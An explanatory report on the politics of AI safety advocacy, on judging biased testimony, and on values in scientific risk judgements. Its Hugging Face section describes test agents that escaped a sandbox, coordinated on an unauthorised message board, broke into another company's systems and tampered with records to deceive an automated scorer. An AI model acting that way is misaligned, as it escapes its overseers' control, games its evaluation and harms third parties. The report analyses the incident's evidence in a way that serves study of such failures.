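# AI safety and the politics of its advocates

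## What is meant by AI safety, and who argues for it?

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. Unless stated otherwise, this report means catastrophic harm, in which people lose control of a powerful system or someone uses one to kill on a large scale. Advocates of AI safety include researchers, campaigners, donors, politicians and some of the companies that build the systems. Critics say that many of these advocates are working to advance something else, such as the Democratic Party, a philosophical movement called effective altruism, a large company's market position or a billionaire donor's programme. Few voters or legislators can check the technical warnings themselves, so arguments about whether a warning is true often become arguments about the person who gave it.

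In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. He had worked there for roughly four months and had previously worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he wrote that his former colleagues "earnestly believe" AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post drew more than 100 million views, according to an AFP explainer published in The Standard.

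Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making a system's behaviour match what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but questioned his claims about the future and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

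Others attacked Coxon himself. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). The conservative site RedState then relayed a report by the outlet Pirate Wires in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026). Pirate Wires had obtained an email in which a communications firm with clients in the AI safety movement tried to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September. On the same day, a Fox News host asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties, and he replied "Not at all." He did tell the Washington Post that he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to spread the post, though only after publishing it.

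If the email is genuine, Coxon's denial looks false, or at best careless. But someone whose interviews are booked by a publicist can still be right, and nothing in the email bears on what AI systems will do. Sacks soon faced similar scrutiny. Kaloi (2026), in *Wall Street Journal Reports Officials Researched David Sacks*, relayed a report that Trump officials had privately looked into whether Sacks could profit from blocking regulation. Even if he could, that would not refute his case against regulation either.

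### The senses of "AI safety"

Axios' 2024 explainer *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* traces the phrase "AI safety" to researchers who worried, about a decade earlier, that an advanced system would develop aims hostile to humanity. This risk is called loss of control, meaning that a system acts against its developer's wishes and people cannot stop it. KBIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing* recounts something similar that happened on a small scale in the summer of 2026, when groups of OpenAI's software agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, without alerting any human. Misuse is a different risk, in which the system obeys a person who wants to do harm, for example by making a biological weapon.

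Three other meanings of AI safety have little to do with catastrophe. The first is reliability, or whether a system does its job consistently, so that an app for identifying mushrooms does not label a toxic one as edible. The second is avoiding bias, such as a lending or hiring program penalising people for their skin colour or sex. The third is preventing offensive output, which includes slurs, hate speech and conspiracy theories from a chatbot.

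Safety engineers object to treating even the technical meanings of AI safety as interchangeable. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) draws on the engineer Nancy Leveson to argue that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A model that carries out every instruction perfectly is reliable, but dangerous when used by someone who intends harm. An AI weather forecast for aviation may be wrong fairly often and do no damage if the surrounding procedures keep a bad forecast from causing an accident. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) similarly argues that a system aligned with its developer's intent is not necessarily safe, and that developers who equate alignment with safety can skip the work of finding out what harm the system might do.

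Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety research, and the definition they choose changes what they find. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) sorted papers into eight clusters of "safety and reliability" research, one of which was ethics and bias. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted only work on misalignment, misuse, loss of control, catastrophic risk and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It put social bias in language models under ethics, except where a paper treated bias mainly as a problem of the most advanced systems. A study of racial bias in a chatbot would therefore count as safety research in the first survey but usually not in the second. The stated reason for the narrow definition is that leading developers use it in their own safety frameworks to determine which risks trigger action. The philosophical paper *What Is AI Safety?*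 (2025) instead argues against any sharp disciplinary line between catastrophic and lesser harms.

The ambiguity became political outside the universities. After ChatGPT's release in 2022, companies added "guardrails", patches to reduce falsehoods, bias and hate speech in a model's output. Some went too far, so that an image generator might produce an all-Black group portrait of America's founding fathers. Many on the right took such results as proof that the big AI companies had become "woke". According to Axios, Elon Musk led an effort to redefine AI safety as the removal of limits on a model's output.

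The dispute over guardrails has since reached federal purchasing. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* explains that agencies must now determine whether the language models they buy comply with two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". These are rules about what a model tells its users. A model could satisfy both and still break out of a test environment or help someone culture a pathogen, and failing them would not necessarily make it a threat to anyone's life.

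Still, critics who treat catastrophe prevention and content rules as one programme have some grounds for doing so, because developers often use much the same methods to train a model to refuse a racist joke and a request for bomb instructions, and describe both as safety. People who first encountered the word as a chatbot's excuse for not answering have some reason to distrust it in a warning about extinction. The word's vagueness also benefits companies that claim to support AI safety. Nearly everyone makes that claim, much as nearly everyone claims to support "election integrity", and a company that has only reduced its model's mistakes can announce progress on safety. *Whose Safety?* puts general reliability gains in a separate class to prevent this.

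### Advocates and opponents

Some advocates of AI safety are academics. Geoffrey Hinton, who used to work at Google and whose work on deep learning helped start the modern era of AI, warns that a model more intelligent than humans could become autonomous. He and researchers like him want governments to regulate advanced AI before that happens.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. The Standard traces its intellectual roots to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also make larger sacrifices to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. The movement took shape from 2007 around groups such as GiveWell, which compares charities by results. Its main causes are still global poverty, farmed animals and global catastrophic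 risk. Many members came to the last of these through longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. On that view, human extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it also prevents all later generations from existing.

EA is closely tied to rationalism, an online community that formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who began warning in the 2000s that a superintelligent AI might kill everyone. The two groups overlap so heavily that KBIA lists Yudkowsky as an effective altruist, while The Standard places him at the centre of rationalism. Both groups want to reduce the risk of extinction, and EA donors fund much of the research aimed at doing so. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a memo circulating in the White House in September 2026 said EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline".

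People at the AI companies are another group, and they are divided. In July 2026 about 1,300 employees of the leading American AI developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. The figure comes from *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a Stanford Review article hostile to the letter. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk have also called for a slower pace. Amodei later set out five things that AI legislation should include, as thezvi noted in *AI #197*. OpenAI's leaders don't all want the same thing, however. Its president, Greg Brockman, co-founded Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections) that campaigns against candidates who favour regulation.

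Consumer and labour groups mostly focus on harm that people can already see. Consumer organisations want companies to be liable in court for dangerous products, especially chatbots for children, and unions want a say in how employers use AI to monitor or replace workers.

Progressive politicians share some of those aims and go further. Senator Bernie Sanders wants an immediate pause in AI development until scientists establish clear safety rules, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Many progressives also want limits on data centres, which is a separate issue. *AISN #85*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, which works on AI risk, notes that local campaigns have focused on environmental damage, noise and electricity bills. It says such limits are unlikely to prevent a catastrophe, because builders can move to another state or country and engineers can improve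 models without extra computing power.

On the populist right, Steve Bannon, once Trump's strategist, and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson worry about jobs, child safety, the political power of technology companies and threats to religious and traditional life. Bannon appeared with Sanders at a conference in Washington in September 2026 to demand restrictions on AI. He wants slower development and a national regulator. He also wants to cut China off from American AI technology, while Sanders wants to sign an agreement with China.

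The most committed opponents are the effective accelerationists, who expect AI to cure diseases and raise living standards and so want it to advance as fast as possible. The "tech right", which includes Sacks and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, agrees and adds that regulation would let China overtake the United States. Adherents of the "AI as a normal technology" view reject predictions of both utopia and doom. The AI ethics camp, whose best-known advocate is the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, wants stronger rules on bias, surveillance and the exploitation of workers, but argues that talk of extinction distracts from these problems. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) records some academics' criticism that the safety field's ties to EA, longtermism and rationalism produced ideological sameness and shut out other voices.

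### Claims, values, proposals and motives

With so many camps, sorting statements by kind works better than sorting them by who makes them. Suppose a researcher tells a legislative committee that an AI model could escape its developer's control, that a 1% chance of this is too high, and that developers should therefore have to let in outside auditors. A reporter then discovers that the researcher gives money to one party.

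The statement that a model could escape is a risk claim, meaning a claim about what AI systems can do or how likely a harm is, and evidence can support or undermine it. The Hugging Face episode supports a weak version, because agents did things their developer had not approved and did not at first know about. It does not show that a developer could permanently lose control.

Saying that a 1% chance is too high is a value judgement, a statement about how bad an outcome is or how much risk is acceptable. Whether the chance is in fact 1% is part of the risk claim. No experiment can show how much risk people ought to accept. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites an engineering standard that defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", so even an engineer who certifies a machine as safe relies on somebody's view of what is tolerable.

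The demand for audits is a policy proposal, meaning a specific rule or action that supporters say would reduce a risk. Whether it is worth adopting depends on what auditors would find, what developers would do about it, and how much the audits would cost.

The donations are on record, but a reporter has to infer the motive from them, and such inferences easily go wrong. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, co-founded Public First Action, a pro-regulation network that has received $40 million from Anthropic. McHugh reports in *Leading AI safety advocate likely to run for president* that the network also spent millions backing Republicans in 2026, which one would not expect from Carson's party label alone. Amodei gave the network $1 million of his own money, and more Americans think he is a Republican than a Democrat.

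Each of the four can be false while the others are true. Perhaps no model can escape, because developers' containment is better than the researcher thinks. A 1% chance of escape would still be too high, and auditors might still be worth paying because they catch security holes. Or perhaps the model can escape, but a listener who expects AI to cure cancer accepts a 1% risk without disputing any fact about the model. Perhaps the risk is real and intolerable but the audits are useless, because developers choose what the auditors see. The researcher may also turn out to give to both parties, or to one out of family loyalty, and neither would affect the testimony.

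The case for audits uses the risk claim and the value judgement as premises. If either is wrong, that case fails, and anyone who still wants audits needs a different one. The donations are not a premise, so leaving them out does not affect the argument's strength.

Sacks's replies to the Coxon affair concern motive, policy and evidence. "Orchestrated" is a claim about motive. Mint's *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by fear-mongering playbook* reports his view that developers should be liable for their products and that no new regulation is needed. That is a view about policy, and a person could hold it while believing every word of Coxon's warning. His best question was about evidence, when he asked what Coxon had actually brought forward. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter that sides with Sacks, notes that when WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners,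 Coxon said "No, not yet", and that he produced no hidden document or data. It also concedes that no document shows that the donor it suspects, the investor Jaan Tallinn, directed anyone's post.

Sacks's question deserves an answer whatever he stands to gain. Part of the answer is that Coxon's honesty does matter, because he was testifying about what his colleagues believe and outsiders cannot look inside the companies. They need not rely on Coxon alone, however, since Hubinger has publicly agreed. His agreement confirms that at least one senior person at Anthropic holds the belief, but not that the belief is correct.

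## When does it matter who is making a claim?

Rejecting Jacob Coxon's warning because a publicist tried to book his interviews would be an example of the genetic fallacy, which is treating the origin of a claim as if it settled whether the claim is true. The usual illustration is the chemist August Kekulé, who said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing, in a vision of a snake seizing its own tail. The dream was not evidence about benzene, but other chemists could test the proposed structure, and their tests supported it.

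A related mistake is the circumstantial ad hominem, which rejects a claim because it conflicts with the speaker's own conduct or situation. The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton used the example of a parent who smokes and tells a child not to. The child dismisses the advice because the parent smokes. The parent may well be a hypocrite, but that does not change the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Dario Amodei of Anthropic faces a similar objection, that he would not be building AI if he really believed it could kill everyone. He may be inconsistent, or he may think the race to build AI is safer with a cautious company in it, but neither explanation affects whether a model can escape its developer's control.

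Walton treated the charge of bias, that a speaker stands to gain if people believe them, as a separate type of ad hominem argument, though many textbooks group it with the circumstantial type. He also denied that ad hominem arguments are always fallacious. A critic can fairly mention a speaker's interests to question how far anyone should take their word, but it is a fallacy to offer those interests as a refutation of what the speaker says.

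C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian apologist, coined the word "Bulverism" in the 1940s for assuming without argument that an opponent is wrong and then explaining why he believes what he does. He named it after an invented character, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he only says so because he is a man. Lewis gave the example of a man who calculates that he has plenty of money in the bank. A friend who suspects wishful thinking has to check the sums to find out whether the man is right. The man's wishes are relevant only if the sums turn out to be wrong, in which case they may explain the mistake.

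Lewis also noticed that both sides can dismiss a view by explaining why someone holds it. One person says that safety researchers fear AI because they read too much science fiction, and another says that investors dismiss the danger because they own the shares. Both could be right about the psychology without addressing whether AI is dangerous. A motive explains why someone speaks, but people have motives for saying true things as well as false ones. Makers of smoke alarms, for example, profit from the true belief that houses catch fire.

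### Taking someone's word for it

Facts about the person making a claim matter when listeners cannot check the claim themselves. Voters and legislators mostly cannot check claims about AI safety, so they have to rely on testimony.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) gives the example of a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes closed, who hears someone nearby describing the make and colour of passing cars. The driver has some reason to believe what he hears. Then he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The descriptions could still be correct, but the driver no longer has any reason to think so.

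Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He thought the layperson could look at how well each one argues, how many other experts agree, what credentials each has, what each stands to gain, and how often each has been right before. He argued that the layperson should trust one expert more if there is excellent evidence that the other is biased, no such evidence about the first, and nothing else to go on. Those conditions rarely hold in arguments about AI. A safety researcher may need grants from people who fear AI, and an investor may need buyers for shares in AI companies. When both experts have similar stakes, their interests do not help the layperson choose.

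Bias can distort testimony without anyone lying. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the gap may come from companies choosing to study the drugs they expect to do well, so it does not show that any particular report was wrong. But it gives readers a reason to treat favourable company-sponsored reports with more caution and to pay attention to unfavourable ones.

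He worried more about a bias that runs through a whole field, because outsiders have trouble seeing it. Researchers competing for money might routinely overstate the strength of their evidence, and colleagues with the same incentive might not object. This could affect both AI safety research, since frightened donors give more, and the much larger business of building AI, since hopeful investors also give more.

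Bias matters less once a speaker supplies evidence that others can examine. Goldman distinguishes between accepting a conclusion because one can follow the argument for it and accepting it because the speaker's impressive arguing suggests that she is the better expert. The speaker's honesty matters much only in the second case. An advocate who publishes a test that other laboratories can rerun therefore needs little trust from readers, whereas Coxon needed a good deal because he was reporting what his colleagues believed.

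### How much a biased warning is worth

The likelihood ratio from probability theory can quantify the discount. It measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the evidence is that a certain person has issued a warning.

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4. A neutral assessor examines the model and would issue a warning with probability 0.8 if it were dangerous and 0.1 if it were not. The likelihood ratio for a warning is therefore 0.8 divided by 0.1, or 8. If the assessor warns, the legislator multiplies her odds by 8 and gets 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

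Now suppose the warning comes from a committed advocate, who would warn with probability 0.95 if the model were dangerous and 0.85 if it were not. The ratio is only 1.12, so the legislator's estimate rises from 20% to 22%. She learns very little because she would probably have heard the warning even if the model were safe. She learns more if the same advocate declares the model safe. The advocate would do that with probability 0.05 if the model were dangerous and 0.15 if it were not, so her odds that the model is dangerous fall by two thirds, and her estimate drops from 20% to 8%.

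A developer who wants to sell the model leans the opposite way. With the same numbers reversed, it would call a safe model safe with probability 0.95 and a dangerous one safe with probability 0.85. All these figures are invented, but they show how the calculation works when the same rule applies to everyone.

| What the legislator hears | Probability if dangerous | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Her new estimate |
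|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral assessor warns | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8.00 | 67% |
| Neutral assessor says "safe" | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 5% |
| Advocate warns | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 22% |
| Advocate says "safe" | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 8% |
| Developer warns | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 43% |
| Developer says "safe" | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 18% |

The legislator learns about as little from the developer's reassurance as from the advocate's alarm. But a warning from the developer more than doubles the legislator's estimate. The same goes for an investor who has called AI risk a fantasy for years and then says one particular model frightens him.

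The political scientist Randall Calvert showed in a 1985 paper on biased political advice that a leader choosing between two options can sometimes gain more from an adviser who shares her leaning than from a neutral one. That adviser usually tells her to do what she would have done anyway, but when he recommends the opposite, the advice is surprising enough to change her mind. A statement against a speaker's leaning carries more weight than that speaker's other statements, but not necessarily more than a neutral person's. In the table, the neutral assessor's "safe" moves the estimate further than the advocate's does.

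Discounting a biased warning moves the listener's estimate of the danger back towards where it started, but not below it. After the advocate's warning, her estimate is 22%, still above the 20% she started with. People who conclude from a stage-managed publicity campaign that AI must be harmless are treating the warning as evidence of safety. That would make sense only if advocates were less likely to warn about dangerous models than about harmless ones.

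How much to discount a claim also depends on what the speaker would have said if the facts had been different, and party membership and shareholdings are poor evidence of that. Suppose an equally passionate advocate would warn about 95% of dangerous models but only 30% of harmless ones. Her warning raises the estimated probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 44%. To tell the two advocates apart, a listener would have to check their records to see whether either has ever examined a model and said it was fine. The listener should also check whether an investor who denies the risk has ever admitted that a model was dangerous.

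It is not always clear which way a speaker is biased. When a company says that its own product is dangerous, it may be admitting a problem or advertising, since a system that can do terrible things sounds as if it can also do valuable ones. Zvi, a newsletter writer who shares many of the advocates' fears, replies that AI companies discourage their staff from talking about existential risk, which they would hardly do if such talk were good marketing. That is a fair answer to the idea that every warning is a sales pitch, but a company might still want frightening statements to come only from its chief executive, in words that its lawyers have approved.

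### When several witnesses count as one

About 1,300 people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter from AI company employees. Their signatures could amount to that many pieces of evidence or only a handful, depending on how the signatories reached their opinions.

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has already heard from the guru learns nothing by polling the followers. He proves this by splitting the likelihood ratio for two witnesses, X and Y, into two parts:

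Ratio for both warnings = [P(X warns, if dangerous) ÷ P(X warns, if not)] × [P(Y warns, if dangerous and X has warned) ÷ P(Y warns, if not dangerous and X has warned)]

The first brackets contain the ratio for X alone, and the second contain what Y adds. If Y always follows X, both probabilities in the second brackets are 1, so Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing by repeating X's warnings 40% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Y's agreement counts only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

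One warning from a neutral assessor in the table takes the legislator from 20% to 67%. A second warning from a neutral assessor who ran a separate test brings the combined ratio to 64 and takes her to 94%. If the second assessor only repeated the first one's report, she should stay at 67%. A more realistic case is in between, where the second assessor checks the first one's work and agrees with 90% of correct warnings and 60% of mistaken ones. Agreement from that assessor should take her to 75%.

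Warnings from committed advocates add little evidence, even when they are fully independent of each other. Ten such warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.12, would together raise the estimate from 20% to 43%, the same increase as one warning from the developer.

David Coady replied to Goldman in *When experts disagree* (2006) that the principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to take his objection seriously is that people choose whom to follow. If the guru's followers chose him because they are good at spotting reliable people, their number is some evidence that he is reliable. But this is evidence about the guru as a source, and a listener still cannot treat each follower as having assessed the question independently.

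Shared money and training can make advocates' opinions less independent. A donor who gives grants only to people already worried about AI will get grantees who agree. A training programme that assigns everyone the same essays will pass on any mistakes in them. Researchers who live on the same fund all have a reason to keep their doubts quiet. None of this makes them wrong, and Goldman allows that a second opinion adds weight if its holder reached it separately, or studied the first person's reasons and would have caught an error. It therefore matters whether members of the group publish criticism of each other's work, and whether anyone changes their mind as a result. The same caution applies to their opponents. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz run the same investment firm, so when both say that regulation would be ruinous, the claim does not come from two unconnected people.

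Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence a layperson has. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in the next century, but anyone there on the day can see whether a prediction was right. The Economist made a similar argument in an editorial that Hindustan Times reprinted as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*. It complained that critics find it easier "to play the nerd than the ball", and credited effective altruists with repeatedly predicting how fast AI would advance. That record deserves some weight, and it does not depend on anyone's motives. However, it is better evidence about the speed of progress than about extinction, and if a movement publishes many frightening scenarios, a few will come true by chance.

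### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a real case on which to test these rules. It began when software agents escaped the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Several organisations have described what happened, and each had its own reasons to slant its account.

Hugging Face spoke first, on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had entered part of the company's infrastructure and left more than 17,000 recorded events behind. A company that has been breached looks better if the attacker was formidable. Hugging Face also advised other companies to keep a capable model on their own machines, which suits a business built on sharing such models. But it said it did not know whose model had powered the attack, so it could not have been trying to hurt or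 protect OpenAI.

Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. Admitting this was against the company's interests. Zvi notes that a legal advocacy group has since sued it over the attack and that California's attorney general has served it with an investigative subpoena. OpenAI had no obvious reason to say this if it were false.

Other parts of the same statement suited OpenAI better. Its reference to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" was an admission that could also serve as advertising. It also said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally, which was incomplete. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that an internal alert came only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer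 to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.

OpenAI itself supplied these unflattering details in August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew on the company's technical report for its account of the signs staff had missed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a team at the company had noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not grasp the significance of what the team had seen. So the admission that hurt OpenAI in July has stood, but its more flattering sentence needed a good deal of correction.

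The outside investigation came from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies ways to keep untrustworthy models under control. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation had communicated on an improvised, unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

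Readers who distrust the AI safety movement have reasons to discount this report. All three investigators have ties to effective altruism. METR, which does this kind of work, had also publicly called for independent researchers to investigate such incidents, according to the technology site The Decoder. Readers who distrust OpenAI have different reasons. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could examine and could remove any non-public information from what they published. It didn't pay them, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free computing on its models. METR disclosed that it depends on good relations with AI companies and that its wish not to scare them off had influenced its judgement calls about drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. So the investigators had some reason to make the incident sound alarming and some reason to go easy on OpenAI, and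 outsiders can't tell which was stronger.

METR and Redwood also count as one source, because they published a single report and, as Wijk and colleagues state, the Redwood researcher was contracting with METR at the time. Their evidence came from OpenAI and included about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had done and "thought". The transcripts were far too long to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators admitted they could not rule out that the model had misled them.

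A sceptic who rejects the whole investigation still has Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's confession, which together establish that AI agents left a test environment and broke into another company's systems without a person directing them. The Stanford Review, which lists the investigators' connections at length, does not dispute this. It accuses effective altruists of exploiting "a standalone cybersecurity incident", so its complaint is about how people used the event. But the sceptic does lose most of the detail about how many agents took part, how they organised themselves and why they did it.

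Companies with opposed interests confirmed some fairly basic facts. Hugging Face, the victim, and OpenAI, the culprit, agree that the break-in happened, that OpenAI caused it and that it ended on 13 July. The transcripts fit that date. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, adds that JFrog, a software company, confirmed fixing a flaw in its product that the agents had used, which vendors don't like to announce. Modal Labs, a cloud provider, said the agents had reached its platform too. Hugging Face later clarified that they had got in through a customer's unprotected program and had not compromised Modal's own infrastructure.

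Hugging Face and OpenAI did not stay opposed for long. OpenAI contributed to the detailed timeline that Hugging Face published in late July and admitted the company to a programme that gives security teams access to its models. Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI in OpenAI's announcement. The short disclosure of 16 July is therefore stronger independent evidence than the longer, better-informed timeline that followed.

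Who is making a claim matters most for the question of motive. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline, in which the company infers that the agents wanted to cheat on their test by stealing the answers. OpenAI had said the same on 21 July. Their agreement counts for less than that of two independent sources, because Hugging Face could see only what happened on its own systems and wrote the timeline with OpenAI's help. Wijk and colleagues, who had the agents' recorded reasoning, concluded instead that the agents already had a way to produce answers and mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make those answers look honestly earned. OpenAI's August account also included this explanation, but it is not separate confirmation, because OpenAI had drawn on the outside investigation.

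A safety researcher might expect to find machines covering their tracks, but the investigators also reported details that made the story less sinister. In the cases they saw, the agents' stated reason for tampering with records was always to fool the automated scorer, never a human. All the successful tampering they found was small in scale. As the investigators understood it, OpenAI's scorer didn't even run the kind of check the agents were trying to defeat, so the tampering was pointless. People determined to frighten the public would have left out at least some of this. The investigators' explanation is probably right, though it rests on evidence from a single company.

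Some of OpenAI's reassurances have much less evidence to support them. In July it said it had found no other activity as severe as the attack on Hugging Face, and in August it described a long list of improvements to its security. Any company in its position would want to say these things. The agreed terms of the outside investigation excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes and whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. Forlini also points out that OpenAI's technical report left out the instructions it had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues partly fill that gap, reporting that OpenAI instructed the agents to use only one permitted method.

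Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of corporate security chiefs reviewed, is a possible source from outside the AI safety world. It states flatly that no human directed the attack. But it appeared on 27 July, after both companies had made their first statements, so their review strengthens the case only if they had seen evidence of their own. If they relied on OpenAI's announcement like everyone else, their independence from effective altruism doesn't make the claim more credible.

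How much one can infer about future catastrophe from the incident is another question. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". One of the investigators used the same phrase on the blog Planned Obsolescence and added that it might be the last one we get, but presented this as a personal view, separate from the joint report. A reader can accept every figure in that report and still expect many more warning shots.

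## Which parts of the case for AI safety depend on contested values?

Two people can accept the same account of the Hugging Face break-in and still disagree about whether governments should slow AI down. They may disagree about how likely something worse is. Even if they agree on that, they may disagree about how much money they would give up, or how many medicines they would allow to be delayed, to avoid it. Values also affect how likely people think it is, because they influence how much evidence a person wants before accepting a claim about risk.

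### How much evidence is enough

No amount of evidence makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. A chemist should want very strong evidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison. A factory inspector can pass a batch of belt buckles on weaker evidence because a faulty buckle does little harm. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had not insisted on being surer.

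Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. If Rudner was right, scientists make value judgements as part of their work, because they have to weigh one kind of mistake against the other.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let whoever has to act decide. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor inoculating children needs to be surer of the batch than a vet inoculating pet monkeys. A laboratory that declares the batch safe forces one standard on both, but if it reports, say, a 99% probability that the batch is clean, the doctor can refuse it and the vet can use it.

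Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he considered this one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that physics books present Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving them a probability.

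Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, pointed to the choices that scientists make before they have any probability to report. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats fed dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and pathologists later re-examined the same liver slides twice. Among 50 female rats on the middle dose, the original study found 20 with liver tumours, a 1980 reading for the Environmental Protection Agency found 27, and a 1990 reading for the paper industry found 9. The 1990 team used newer rules for classifying growths, but its seven pathologists still disagreed and had to settle cases by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin limits after the 1990 reading.

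A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth harmless will miss some cancers, which may expose the public to more dioxin. One who calls them all tumours will burden industry with unnecessary rules. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally keep concern about these consequences from affecting the count, but here it could not, because the higher doses left visible signs of poisoning on the slides.

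Douglas did not think this allows scientists to believe what they like. Values can affect how much evidence someone demands, but they are not evidence. A pathologist may decide to count doubtful growths as tumours because she thinks a missed cancer is worse than needless regulation, but she should not let her wish to have dioxin banned lead her to see a tumour. Some philosophers still side with Jeffrey and say she should record the doubtful slides as doubtful. That is good advice where it is practical, but a long experiment involves more small decisions than anyone could report.

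### Declaring a model dangerous

AI developers face Rudner's problem whenever they test a new model. The leading companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for dangerous abilities and the precautions to take when a model crosses one. Someone at the company has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model would help amateurs with the laboratory work behind a biological weapon. It gives 40 volunteers a harmless task that needs similar skills, and lets half of them use the model. In this invented example, nine of the 20 with the model succeed, compared with five of the 20 without it. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 16% of the time. Many scientists call a result significant only if that figure is below 5%. By that standard, the developer hasn't shown that the model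 helps and can release it. With a 20% standard, the same result would be significant and would count against releasing the model.

The 5% convention guards against false alarms. A false alarm here would lose the company some sales and keep a useful product from its customers for a while, whereas missing a real danger could leave available a model that helps someone start an epidemic. Anyone who thinks the epidemic is much worse has a reason to act on evidence that falls short of the 5% threshold. But if so little evidence were required that every model counted as dangerous, the test would burden everyone without distinguishing dangerous models from harmless ones.

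On Jeffrey's view, the developer should publish the nine and the five and let others apply their own standards. A government laboratory, for example, might accept a risk that would be intolerable in a product for the public. Publishing both numbers would be better than announcing only that the model had passed. But the developer still has to decide whether to release the model, so it must choose a standard unless a regulator takes over that decision.

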